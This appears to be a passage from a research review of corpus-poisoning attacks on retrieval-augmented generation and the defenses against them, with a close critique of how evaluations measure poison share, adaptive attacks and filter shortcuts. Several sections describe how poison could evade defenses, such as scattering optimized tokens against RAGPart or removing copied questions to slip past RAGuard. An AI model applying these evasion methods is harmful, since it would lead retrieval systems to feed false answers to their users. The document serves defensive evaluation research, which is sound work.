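The MS MARCO figures in the reproduction are probably based on very few queries. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries for this collection, but every rate from a single run, such as 95.3 or 25.6 percent, is a multiple of 1/43. One of the TREC query sets for the same corpus has 43 queries. If they used that set, each query accounts for 2.3 percentage points, and the fall from 13.9 to 4.7 percent for one version of DPR is a difference of four queries. The correction for Contriever-ms, from 34.9 to 95.3 percent, is far too large for the small number of queries to matter. Their later study, which uses the full set, gives a similar rate of 89.3 percent.

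When Zhang and colleagues repeated PoisonedRAG's black-box attack for their benchmark, it produced the false answer for 62 percent of Natural Questions queries, compared with the 97 percent that Zou and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model. The original experiments used PaLM 2, which Google has since withdrawn, and the benchmark uses GPT-4o-mini.

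Their retrieval scores support this explanation. They measure retrieval of the poison with an F1 score, which is 1 when the top five results contain all the poisoned passages and nothing else. PoisonedRAG scored 0.96, so its passages were retrieved but misled the language model less often. Attacks that planted explicit instructions succeeded on at least 94 percent of the same questions, so GPT-4o-mini was not hard to mislead in general. PoisonedRAG's lower success rate therefore does not mean that retrievers have become safer. A defense tested with GPT-4o-mini would start from an attack success rate 35 points lower than in the original setup.

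### Attacks made with the defense in mind

Most defense results come from tests against poison designed to fool an undefended retriever. A real attacker may know or guess which defense is running and change the poison to evade it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. A defense that has been tested only against non-adaptive attacks may succeed only because of features of those attacks that an attacker could easily change.

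Chang and colleagues tested three simple defenses, both against the original attack and against an attacker who adapted to the defense. The first defense rephrases the user's query before the search. It slightly reduced retrieval of the original poison, but poison designed for several phrasings was retrieved as often as before the defense. The second removes text with high perplexity. It could detect the original poison, but after a simple change to the text, the poison had lower perplexity than clean documents and was still retrieved. The third hides random tokens, which had little effect even before the attacker adapted.

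These results count against the three defenses but may not apply to others. RAGMask, for example, also hides tokens, but it does not choose them at random, so it has a much better chance of finding the poison. Chang and colleagues also did not test rerankers or systems that combine vector search with word matching.

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that RAGPart would be hard to evade. They expect that the averaging would force an attacker to use poisoned fragments with unusually long vectors, which are hard to produce and easy to detect. They do not test this with an attack designed to defeat the averaging.

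Their own analysis points to another way around the defense, which is to poison more of the passage. They count a group of fragments as compromised if at least two of its members contain poison, and RAGPart is safe in their analysis if fewer than half of the groups are compromised. With five fragments in groups of three, poison in two fragments compromises three of the ten groups. If three fragments contain poison, the number is

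C(5, 3) − C(2, 3) − 3 × C(2, 2) = 10 − 0 − 3 = 7

Seven of ten is over half, so the guarantee no longer applies. Such an attack might still fail, because the averaging may dilute the poison. Cutting passages into at least seven fragments would restore the guarantee, but smaller fragments lower search quality. On FiQA, going from five fragments to ten reduced the success rate from 60 to 45 percent.

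A version of HotFlip that spreads its tokens throughout the document comes closest to testing this weakness. With E5 on Natural Questions, its hit rate was 15 percent without a defense and 8 percent with RAGPart, so more than half of the successful attacks still worked. On FiQA, RAGPart stopped all of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The difference between the two datasets may be due to chance. This version of the attack ran for only 30 steps, and the longer runs used ordinary HotFlip.

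Spreading poison tokens through a text is practical. When Chang and colleagues scattered their ten tokens at random, without optimizing them again, the text still reached the top five at least 80 percent of the time on five of eight models. The rate fell to 22 percent on Contriever and 6 percent on OpenAI's model. A convincing test of RAGPart would optimize scattered tokens directly against the averaged vectors for at least 100 steps, the number ordinary HotFlip needed to poison E5.

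## What does the share of poison in a corpus tell us?

Papers on corpus poisoning often report that the poison made up a tiny part of the corpus, such as 0.02 percent. This share is a poor guide to how strong the attack was because it depends mostly on the size of the corpus and the number of questions attacked. Whether a poisoned passage reaches the results depends on the few clean passages that score highest for the same query.

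### Three ratios for one attack

Researchers can divide the number of poisoned passages by three different totals:

poison share = poisoned passages in the corpus / all passages in the corpus

poison per query = poisoned passages in the corpus / targeted queries

pool share = poisoned passages in the candidate pool / all passages in the candidate pool

The candidate pool is the limited set of passages that a reranker or filter examines for one query.

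The usual PoisonedRAG test uses five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions, and these 500 passages make up 0.019 percent of the full Natural Questions corpus. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran the same attack on a subset of 24,295 documents, where 500 passages make up about 2 percent. Yin and colleagues gave each query a pool of 50 clean passages and five poisoned ones, so poison made up 9.1 percent of the pool. The table also includes a broad attack like that of Zhong and colleagues, which aims 50 passages at all kinds of queries.

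| Test | Poisoned passages | Clean passages | Poison per query | Share of the passages searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, full Natural Questions | 500 | 2,681,468 | 5 | 0.019% |
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions subset | 500 | 24,295 | 5 | 2.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, one candidate pool | 5 | 50 | 5 | 9.1% |
| Broad attack, full Natural Questions | 50 | 2,681,468 | No fixed targets | 0.0019% |
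| Broad attack, FiQA | 50 | 57,638 | No fixed targets | 0.087% |

In the first three rows, the attacker does the same work for each question, but the share varies almost 500-fold. The share also depends on how many questions the experimenters include. An attacker targeting a single question would add five passages to Natural Questions, a share of 0.0002 percent, and would almost certainly get the same results for that question as in the full test. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which presents an attack using varied poisoned passages, avoids this problem by setting a separate budget for each question, although all the questions use the same corpus.

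When a corpus is very small, a few poisoned passages can make up a large share of it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, tested poison that presents a false answer as a recent correction of the accepted one. They wrote only one poisoned passage per question. In their main runs on Natural Questions, the only clean passages in the corpus were the 115 to 127 labeled relevant to the 100 target questions, so the poison share was 44 to 47 percent.

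Most of these questions have only one relevant passage, so the retriever fills the rest of the list with passages about other questions, and nearly half of those are poisoned. The retrieval measure in this test counts any poisoned passage as a hit, including one written for a different question. A retriever that ranked the collection at random would put poison into about 95 percent of its top-five lists. Lu and colleagues warn against treating these results as measurements of retrieval over the full corpora.

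### The score a poisoned passage has to beat

Take one query and sort the clean passages by score, so that c(1) is the best clean score, c(2) the second best, and so on. Let p(1), p(2) and so on be the scores of the poisoned passages, also from best to worst. Ignoring ties, the top k contains at least one poisoned passage when

p(1) > c(k)

and at least j poisoned passages when

p(j) > c(k − j + 1)

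Neither condition includes the size of the corpus. Extra clean passages matter only if their scores for this query are high enough to raise one of the top k clean scores.

In the following example, k is 5 and the corpus contains one poisoned passage with a score of 0.75.

| Clean passages | Five best clean scores | Poison share | Rank of the poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.0010% | 4 |
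| The same plus 1,000,000 unrelated ones, all below 0.60 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.0001% | 4 |
| The first 100,000 plus 5 good ones, all above 0.75 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.0010% | 9 |

The million unrelated passages cut the poison share by a factor of eleven but do not change what the user sees. The five good passages push the poison out of the results, even though they barely affect the share. They would not push out a poisoned passage with a score of 0.90, which would rank first in all three corpora.

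When a real corpus grows, some of the new text is related to the query and can outscore the poison. Suppose that one in every million ordinary passages does so for a given query. A corpus of 100,000 passages would then contain 0.1 of these on average, and a corpus of 21 million would contain 21, enough to push the poison out of the top ten. If only one in 100 million outscores the poison, even the larger corpus would contain just 0.2 on average. This kind of growth therefore pushes weak poison out of the top results but has little effect on strong poison.

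The second condition also explains how five poisoned passages can make up all the retrieved text in a prompt. With k = 5, this happens if p(5) > c(1), meaning that the lowest-scoring poisoned passage scores higher than the best clean one. PoisonedRAG's passages often meet this condition because each begins with a copy of the question. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, poison made up 96 percent of the top five passages given to the language model on Natural Questions, about 5,000 times its share of the corpus.

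With k = 10, at least half of the list would be clean. The benefit is limited because the extra clean passages may not contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on Natural Questions remained effective as k grew, and they attribute this to how few passages contain the correct answer.

### The same 50 passages in eight corpora

If a larger poison share made an attack stronger, the same passages should work better in smaller collections. Zhong and colleagues used training queries from Natural Questions to create 50 passages to attack Contriever, then added them to other collections. The shares below follow from the corpus sizes they list.

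| Collection | Clean passages | Poison share | Poison hit rate@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 8,600 | 0.58% | 69.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 25,000 | 0.20% | 76.1% |
| FiQA | 57,000 | 0.088% | 94.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 0.029% | 90.0% |
| Quora | 522,000 | 0.0096% | 97.2% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 0.0010% | 100.0% |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 0.0009% | 97.9% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 0.0006% | 95.3% |

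The attack did worst where its share was highest. The rank correlation between poison share and hit rate is −0.81, but a larger share of poison surely doesn't make a corpus safer. The type of query is a more likely explanation. The attack was trained on short questions typed into Google, while ArguAna's queries are whole arguments and those of SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, are paper titles. The type of query apparently mattered more than corpus size, which varied a thousandfold.

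The similarity rule can matter just as much. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, switching from cosine similarity to dot products raised the F1 score for retrieving one attack's poison on Natural Questions from 0.00 to 0.95.

### Adding correct answers

Zhang and colleagues tested a case close to the example with five good passages. They added texts supporting the correct answer to each target question to Natural Questions, which sharply reduced the number of false answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts, and the researchers put the question in front of each one, as PoisonedRAG does with its poison. They added five texts per question in a medium expansion and 30 in a large one. The table shows the results for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG.

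| Corpus | Clean passages | Poison share | Poison among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.0186% | 96% |
| Medium expansion | 2,681,968 | 0.0186% | 48% |
| Large expansion | 2,684,468 | 0.0186% | 19% |

The large expansion made the corpus only 0.1 percent bigger, so the share of poison stayed the same to three digits, but the poison lost four fifths of its places in the search results.

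These figures are close to what random selection would give. In the medium expansion, each question has five poisoned texts and five correct ones, all starting with the question. If each text had an equal chance, the poison would take 50 percent of the places. In the large expansion, it would take five out of 35, or 14 percent. The HotpotQA figures, 50 and 18 percent, fit about as well. Copying the question seems to help true and false texts about equally, so the outcome depends on how many of each there are.

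This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence that the defense would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest enriching a corpus with correct texts as a simple layer of protection. But they knew which 100 questions the attacker had chosen, and an operator usually won't. The operator would also need to know the right answers and be willing to fill the corpus with texts that imitate queries. These texts would also make search quality harder to measure, because they have no relevance labels.

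Some corpora already contain many genuine records that compete closely with poison. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) describes attacks on a system that looks up protein records by their descriptions. Many of its 712,248 records follow the same template. Genuine records closely matched requests that also used the template, and targeted poison was among the 16 retrieved records for 58 percent of those requests. The rate rose to 97 percent for requests in free wording, which genuine records matched less closely.

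The study also included a control in which each inserted record had an unrelated description. None of these records was retrieved in 100 requests, although each added as much to the poison share as a successful one. When the researchers removed genuine records, the success rate of the real attack rose steadily. They conclude that the low rates on the full corpus came from its size and repetitiveness, and that the retriever offered no special protection.

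### Adding ordinary text

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) provides the most detailed test of corpus size. The attack starts from the clean passage that ranks first for a query. It uses the retriever's gradients to change words while keeping the text fluent, then adds a sentence with the false answer. Qian made one poisoned passage for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries and added them all to corpora of different sizes.

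| Clean passages | Poison share | Poison hit rate@10 | Queries tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 3,452 |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 3,452 |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 83.6% | 3,452 |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 3,452 |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 1,500 |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 1,500 |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 1,500 |

At 5 million passages, the poison share is one fiftieth of its level in the smallest corpus, but the hit rate is only 7.1 points lower. Over the whole range, the share falls by a factor of about 210 and the hit rate by 12.2 points, or roughly five points for each tenfold increase in size. This is the slow decline one would expect if most added passages are irrelevant to a given query and a few are strong competitors. (Qian divides by the clean passages alone. Dividing by all passages would turn 3.45 percent into 3.34 percent and hardly affect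 the other rows.)

The corpora in these rows differ in composition as well as size. Qian built the smallest by removing passages from a controlled collection, while every corpus from 361,000 upward contains that whole collection plus a sample of Wikipedia. The collection includes "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but don't answer the question. Many of the strongest competing passages were therefore already present at 361,000, which may be one reason the later decline is gentle. The decline might be steeper in a corpus grown from a purely random sample.

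The last three rows also use a sample of 1,500 queries, with a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points. The hit rate falls by 2.1 points between 1 million and 5 million passages, which could be due to the change of queries. The total drop of 10.4 points between 361,000 and 21 million passages is too large for that change to explain. The added text pushed out about one in eight of the poisoned passages that had previously succeeded.

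Other changes had larger effects than corpus size. When Qian started the attack from random corpus passages instead of the top-ranked ones, the hit rate fell by 22.1 points with the same number of poisoned passages. Adding three poisoned passages per query instead of one raised the hit rate to 94.3 percent. If this run used the main corpus of 361,000 passages, the poison share tripled and the hit rate rose by almost ten points. Shrinking the corpus from 1 million to 361,000 passages also nearly triples the share, but raises the hit rate by only 3.2 points.

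Qian nevertheless treats a low poison share as a strength of an attack. One column in a table comparing 15 methods marks those demonstrated at shares below 0.1 percent. PoisonedRAG has no mark, although its original test on Natural Questions had a share of 0.019 percent. SilentRetrieval has a qualified mark for its result at 0.069 percent. Even with the entries corrected, the column would mainly reflect the sizes of the test corpora.

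### Which ratio fits which attack?

For an attack on chosen questions, the most useful ratio is poison passages per query, reported together with k, because five passages per query can fill a top-five list but only half of a top-ten list. The ratio can be less than one if a single passage targets several questions. Qian optimized one passage for five related queries and got a hit rate of 58.4 percent, compared with 84.6 percent when each query had its own passage. The shared passage therefore kept more than two thirds of the hit rate with a fifth as many passages per query.

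A broad attack has no list of targeted queries, so the total number of poisoned passages describes its budget better. Readers also need to know how varied the test queries are. The results of Zhong and colleagues show that dividing the number of poisoned passages by the size of the corpus adds little.

The poison share does matter to a defender who scans the whole corpus. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of poisoned passages and wrongly removes 5 percent of clean ones. In a pool of five poisoned and 50 clean passages, it removes 4.75 poisoned and 2.5 clean ones on average, so about two thirds of what it deletes is poison. If the same filter scans all of Natural Questions with 500 poisoned passages, it removes 475 of them and about 134,000 clean ones, so only 0.35 percent of what it deletes is poison.

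The relevant ratio for a filter that checks each query's results is the pool share, which can't be worked out from the poison share. In the tests by Kumar and Sahaym, poison made up 1.5 to 2.3 percent of the corpora but 9 to 75 percent of the candidates. When nobody is attacking a query, its pool share is normally zero, in which case every passage the filter removes is a mistake.

A filter's error rates may depend on the pool of documents it examines. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, a detector that examines only the retrieved documents, so extra poison elsewhere in the corpus need not affect it. When the number of retrieved documents increased from five to 20, with five poisoned documents per attacked query throughout, the detection rate rose from 88 to 99 percent, but the false-positive rate rose from 13 to 85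 percent.

### What small pools leave out

A small pool can be a fair test if its 50 clean passages are the 50 that score highest in the full corpus, because leaving out the other 2.68 million then cannot change the undefended top five. But if the pool contains weaker passages than a full search would return, c(k) is too low and poison enters the top five too easily. The undefended system then looks worse than it is, which makes the defense's improvement look larger.

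Small pools are least suitable for defenses that change the vectors. RAGPart and adversarial training can move a passage from rank 5,000 to the top ten, or push the right answer far down the list. A pool chosen with the old vectors would not contain the passages that rise into the results, so a test on that pool could miss much of the loss in search quality. To measure this loss, researchers have to search the full corpus again with the defense in place.

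The main step missing from a controlled-pool test of a reranker such as ProGRank is the first search. In a real system, that search has to find the relevant passage before the reranker can preserve it, and the reranker may need more than 50 candidates to replace those it demotes. A larger pool offers more replacements, but it takes longer to check and contains more clean passages that the reranker could misjudge. Yin and colleagues test ProGRank only on controlled pools and leave larger searches and other pool sizes to future work. Their results show how well it reorders 55 passages, but not how much it would reduce search quality on a corpus of millions.

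## Do filters recognize poison, or the way the test poison was made?

The passages in PoisonedRAG's black-box attack begin with an exact copy of the target question, which clean passages rarely contain. A filter can therefore score well on this poison by detecting the question, even if it cannot recognize a false claim. To test how much filters depend on such shortcuts, Kumar and Sahaym (October 2026) deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, left the rest of the text unchanged, and ran the filters again.

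### Two checks on a set of test poison

Kumar and Sahaym describe a set of poisoned passages by two numbers. Anyone can compute them from the poison, its target questions and the clean corpus, without running a filter:

containment = poisoned passages that contain their target question / all poisoned passages

length overlap = poisoned passages of ordinary length / all poisoned passages

Containment requires the whole question to appear in the passage, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. A passage has ordinary length if its word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean corpus. High containment is a warning sign. Low length overlap is also a warning sign, because a filter could then find the poison by counting words.

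They applied the checks to PoisonedRAG poison in four corpora.

| Corpus | Clean passages | Source | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 24,295 | Part of Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical | 21,000 | Research abstracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial | 24,991 | Financial reports | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal | 33,530 | Contracts cut into 150-word pieces | 1.00 | 0.00 |

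The medical corpus fails both checks. A detector that used only word counts separated its poisoned passages from the clean ones without error. Another that searched only for the target question missed no poison and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of clean passages. Four of the eight scoring systems in the study also missed no poison on this corpus, but that doesn't show they can do more than these two simple detectors. In the legal corpus, the low overlap is due to how the contracts were cut, because any passage that isn't exactly 150 words long stands out.

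The checks are much less useful for predicting how a particular filter will behave. Kumar and Sahaym compared the predicted and actual effects of removing a cue in 90 combinations of corpus, attack and filter. The predicted direction was wrong in 40 of them, which is little better than chance. They defend the checks only as a guide to which corpora make detection look easy, and even that claim rests on just four corpora. Passing both checks also doesn't guarantee that a test is sound, because the poison may have other telltale features.

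### What happened when the question was gone

The study covers ten defenses: seven published filters and three settings of a classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. They kept 40 of each corpus's 100 target questions for evaluation, and each filter checks the ten passages retrieved for a question. They ran four kinds of attack and generated the poison from published templates in 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, they used the original attackers' text, which makes that combination the most convincing part of the study.

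*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter called RAGuard. It splits each retrieved passage in two and measures the perplexity of each half. It deletes the passage if the halves differ by an unusual amount, if either half has unusually high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the query. The first test has an upper and a lower threshold, and the other two have one threshold each. Each threshold cuts off the most extreme 2.5 percent of a sample of passages. If the sample resembles the clean passages being filtered, the false-positive rate should be at most 4 × 2.5 = 10 percent.

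Two other filters compare the retrieved passages with one another: the first stage of *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and RAGDefender (Kim, Lee and Koo, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, 2025). The table gives results, in percent, for PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions. The last row shows the simple detector that looks for the question.

| Filter | Miss rate, with question | Miss rate, without | False-positive rate, with question | False-positive rate, without |
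|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng's RAGuard | 19.1 | 76.3 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Perplexity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 67.8 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DRS (unusual shifts in the vectors) | 85.4 | 93.0 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Contradictions between passages | 93.5 | 86.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5 | 17.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | 1.5 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
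| Question detector | 0.0 | 88.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

In this corpus, deleting the question from the poisoned passages reduced the share that ranked in the top ten for their question only from 99 to 93 percent. But Cheng's RAGuard then let through about 142 of 186 retrieved poisoned passages, up from roughly 38 of 198 with the question included. It still removed about as many clean passages as before, so an operator watching only those removals would not have noticed the change. The question probably helped two of RAGuard's tests detect the poison, by raising the passage's similarity to the query and by making its first half read differently from its second.

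The perplexity filter missed all the poison in both versions. In the GMTP experiments, a perplexity filter removed almost every PoisonedRAG passage, but those experiments used the white-box version of the attack, which optimizes tokens into near-gibberish. Kumar and Sahaym used fluent black-box passages. On medical poison that they generated from PoisonedRAG's template, the perplexity filter missed only 6.2 percent. "Tested against PoisonedRAG" can therefore refer to poison that a perplexity filter catches almost always or never.

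The RAGuard result may not reflect the original filter, because Kumar and Sahaym found no released code and wrote their own version. They set its thresholds on clean search results, while Cheng and colleagues describe using 1,000 random passages from the corpus. Taken literally, the original rule for query similarity would delete almost every retrieved passage, because nearly any passage in the top 15 of 2.7 million is closer to the query than 97.5 percent of random passages. The original experiments must have done something else, so nobody can say how closely the new version matches them.

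Cheng and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.8 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.8 percent against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The lower miss rate may be due to their focus on white-box attacks. Their false-positive rate is harder to accept, because it was 40 percent when they left out the test for high perplexity. The filter deletes any passage that fails at least one test, so adding a test cannot lower the false-positive rate. At least one of the two figures must come from a different rule or different data.

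Re-implementation errors can also distort results. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym's version of DRS deleted 94.5 percent of the clean medical passages because they had fitted it on too few documents. After they corrected this, it deleted 3.5 percent. The rise in RAGuard's miss rate is far too large to be explained by the small sample of 40 questions, but a similar error could have affected it.

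The 93 percent retrieval figure comes from a corpus about a hundredth the size of the full Natural Questions collection. Kumar and Sahaym also tested the poison against the five best clean passages that Contriever finds in the full collection. When the poisoned passages included a copy of the question, an average of 4.79 of the five reached the top five, compared with 2.40 when they did not. Attackers therefore have a practical reason to copy the question, and a filter that recognizes copied questions would remove that advantage. It would still not be a general poison detector, because the attack by Chang and colleagues works without a copied question.

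### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Many detectors give each passage a suspicion score and delete those above a threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the scores without choosing a threshold. Pick one poisoned and one clean passage at random:

AUROC = probability that the poisoned passage has the higher score

AUROC counts ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The miss rate and false-positive rate also depend on the threshold, so they can change completely while AUROC stays the same. In this example, the threshold is 0.5.

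| Poison | Scores of clean passages | Scores of poisoned passages | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a shortcut | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 1 | 0% |
| Without it | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 1 | 100% |

In the second row, the detector still ranks every poisoned passage above every clean one. A threshold of 0.07 would catch all the poisoned passages, but the operator chose 0.5 when poisoned passages scored above 0.9 and has no labeled examples of the new kind.

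Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier had a similar problem. When they lengthened the medical poison to match ordinary documents, the classifier's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but its miss rate at the chosen threshold rose from 0 to 98.6 percent. At a threshold that allowed 5 percent false positives, it would have missed 32.1 percent. The classifier had learned to associate short documents with poison and longer ones with safety. In a related test, a version that couldn't use document length missed only 2.6 percent.

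By coincidence, Cheng's RAGuard also had an AUROC of 0.953 on the Natural Questions poison that included the question. It missed 19.1 percent of that poison, so the same AUROC occurred with miss rates of 19 and 99 percent.

Once the question was removed, RAGuard's scores separated poison from clean text much less well. Its AUROC fell to 0.758, and its miss rate with 5 percent false positives allowed rose from 21.6 to 79.6 percent. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this. Comparing detectors at an equal false-positive rate helps to distinguish this kind of failure from a badly placed threshold.

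A control can also mislead if it changes more than one property of the text. Kumar and Sahaym first lengthened the medical poison, which also changed how natural it looked. The perplexity filter and RAGuard both missed far more of this longer poison, which suggested that they relied on length. But both filters caught everything again in a second control, which had the same length but scrambled wording. Kumar and Sahaym dropped the finding about length, which had been the main result of an earlier draft.

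### What poison did published evaluations use?

Kumar and Sahaym checked 21 published evaluations of defenses, using the papers and any code or data that their authors had released.

| Poison in the main evaluation | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Verifiably contains the target question | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Has neither | 2 |
| Impossible to determine | 6 |

The cues in the second group can be just as easy to spot. In one evaluation, clean passages had exactly 100 words and poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Other evaluations repeated the same false text up to ten times in a passage. The evaluation of GMTP is one of the two in the third group, because its main attack uses optimization to replace tokens. The original evaluation of Cheng's RAGuard is among the six that Kumar and Sahaym could not classify.

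The count of eight may be one too high. It includes TrustRAG because the released code adds the question to the poison, but Zhou and colleagues state that they removed it in all their experiments. Their main results for one language model on Natural Questions support this, since they exactly match the results listed separately for poison without the question.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense would use in practice, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. Counting TrustRAG among the twelve is slightly harsh, because Zhou and colleagues report the share of clean passages that the filter keeps, and subtracting this from 100 percent gives the false-positive rate. Three evaluations removed the question as a control but reported only attack success, so readers can't tell whether this also changed how many clean passages the filter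 deleted.

These counts show that the shortcut was available in many tests, but it inflates a result only if the filter uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defenses in their benchmark and found that those based on detection had a negligible effect on most attacks, even though some of the poison contained the exact question.

Newer papers still leave the question open. *GuardRAG* (October 2026) reports that its filter removes, on average, at least 95 percent of poisoned passages and at most 10 percent of clean ones. The filter removed all the poison on Natural Questions and HotpotQA when tested against what is evidently the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. But that attack's own code inserts the question into the poisoned passages, so the perfect result is weak evidence that the filter recognizes poison until someone repeats the test without the inserted question.

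### Filters that look for similar passages

TrustRAG and RAGDefender depend much less on the question. Both rely on the similarity between passages, because attackers who write several passages for one question tend to write similar ones. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses the same idea, grouping documents by their vectors and removing those that cluster too tightly.

TrustRAG's first stage sorts the vectors of the retrieved passages into two groups and looks for one whose vectors are suspiciously close together. Before deleting a group, it checks how many words the passages share in the same order, because clean passages on one topic can have similar vectors but usually differ in wording. On unpoisoned Natural Questions, the filter deleted 47 percent of clean passages without this check and 15 percent with it.

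RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned. For questions that one passage can answer, it splits the passages into two groups and counts how many passages contain most of the five most prominent words. If more than half do, it uses the size of the larger group as its estimate; otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller group. It then deletes that many passages, choosing those that appear most often in the most similar pairs.

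Kumar and Sahaym ran both filters' released code on the poisoned passages from PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions. In the first test, each filter received the five poisoned passages and the five best clean ones. In the second, it received only the top five of these ten, which is closer to ordinary use. All figures are percentages.

| Filter and test | Poison removed, with question | Poison removed, without | Clean removed, with question | Clean removed, without |
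|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, ten passages | 99.6 | 98.0 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| RAGDefender, ten passages | 88.4 | 83.0 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0 | 85.0 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 24.6 |

With ten passages, removing the question made little difference to either filter. This is strong evidence against the idea that all successful filters only recognize copied questions, especially because it comes from the original code. It also suggests some caution about the re-implementations. The miss rate nearly quadrupled in Kumar and Sahaym's copy of RAGDefender, from 4.5 to 17.2 percent, but rose from 11.6 to 17.0 percent with the released code.

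TrustRAG looks worse in the top-five test. With the question included, poison filled all five places for 86 of the 100 queries, and TrustRAG left the language model with no passages for 84. Deleting everything is reasonable when everything is poisoned, but a filter that always deleted every passage would have scored even better on poison removal. The test also contained only about 21 clean passages across all 100 queries, so TrustRAG's false-positive rate of 9.5 percent means it deleted two of them. That is too few to tell whether it can distinguish clean text from poison.

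The poisoned passages resemble each other because of how the attack was made, since PoisonedRAG writes five for each question. Zhou and colleagues measured detection with an F1 score, which is high only if the filter finds most of the poison and deletes little else. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG's first stage scored 94.3 out of 100 with three poisoned passages per query, 84.9 with two, and 3.1 with one. The score drops so far because a single poisoned passage has no others to resemble. This is partly by design, since TrustRAG keeps such passages for a second stage, in which a language model compares the retrieved text with information learned in training. Used alone to filter search results, however, the first stage offers almost no protection against the single-passage attacks that several recent papers use.

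RAGDefender's main tests don't include this case, because Kim, Lee and Koo always added at least as many poisoned passages as there were clean ones. They also tested poisoned passages that they had made less similar to one another. With the filter, the language model still gave the attacker's answer to no more than 15 percent of questions, compared with 97 percent without it. Making poisoned passages less similar therefore doesn't necessarily defeat RAGDefender, at least when there are many of them.

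### How false positives become lost recall

As GMTP's results on MS MARCO suggested, a filter with a low false-positive rate can still delete many relevant passages. If r is the share of retrieved relevant passages that the filter deletes, and no replacement is relevant, then

recall after filtering = recall before filtering × (1 − r)

Suppose a retriever returns ten clean passages for each of 100 queries, and each query has one relevant passage. The relevant passage is among the ten for 80 queries, so recall@10 is 0.80. A filter with a false-positive rate of 5 percent deletes 50 of the 1,000 passages. The effect on recall depends on which 50 passages it deletes.

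| Relevant passages among the 50 deleted | r | Recall@10 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 24 | 30% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 62.5% | 0.30 |

The false-positive rate is 5 percent in every row. In the second row, the filter deletes relevant passages at the same rate as other passages. In the third row, the filter wrongly treats closeness to the query as a sign of poison. Replacing the deleted passages with lower-ranked ones would recover little, since only 50 new passages would enter the results and few of them are likely to be relevant.

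Cheng and colleagues argue that the clean text their filter deletes is generally irrelevant or of low quality, but they give no recall or nDCG figures. Their evidence is that, without an attack, final answers on Natural Questions were 100 percent correct whether the filter deleted 4, 14 or 20 percent of clean passages. Because accuracy was at its maximum in all three cases, it can't show whether relevant passages were lost.

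Two sets of measurements exist for TrustRAG's false-positive rate on queries that nobody is attacking, and they differ considerably.

| Collection | Zhou and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| HotpotQA | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| MS MARCO | 29.4% | 47.2% |

If TrustRAG deleted relevant MS MARCO passages at these rates, a recall of 0.80 would fall to 0.56 or 0.42, though the true loss could be smaller or larger. The rates may be highest on MS MARCO because web pages often repeat one another, and the filter may flag several good passages about the same fact as a coordinated attack. On HotpotQA, if the filter deleted each of a question's two relevant passages independently at 18.2 percent, it would keep both for 0.818² = 67 percent of the questions that had them. But TrustRAG deletes passages in groups, so it would often delete both passages for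 the same question, and fewer questions would lose any.

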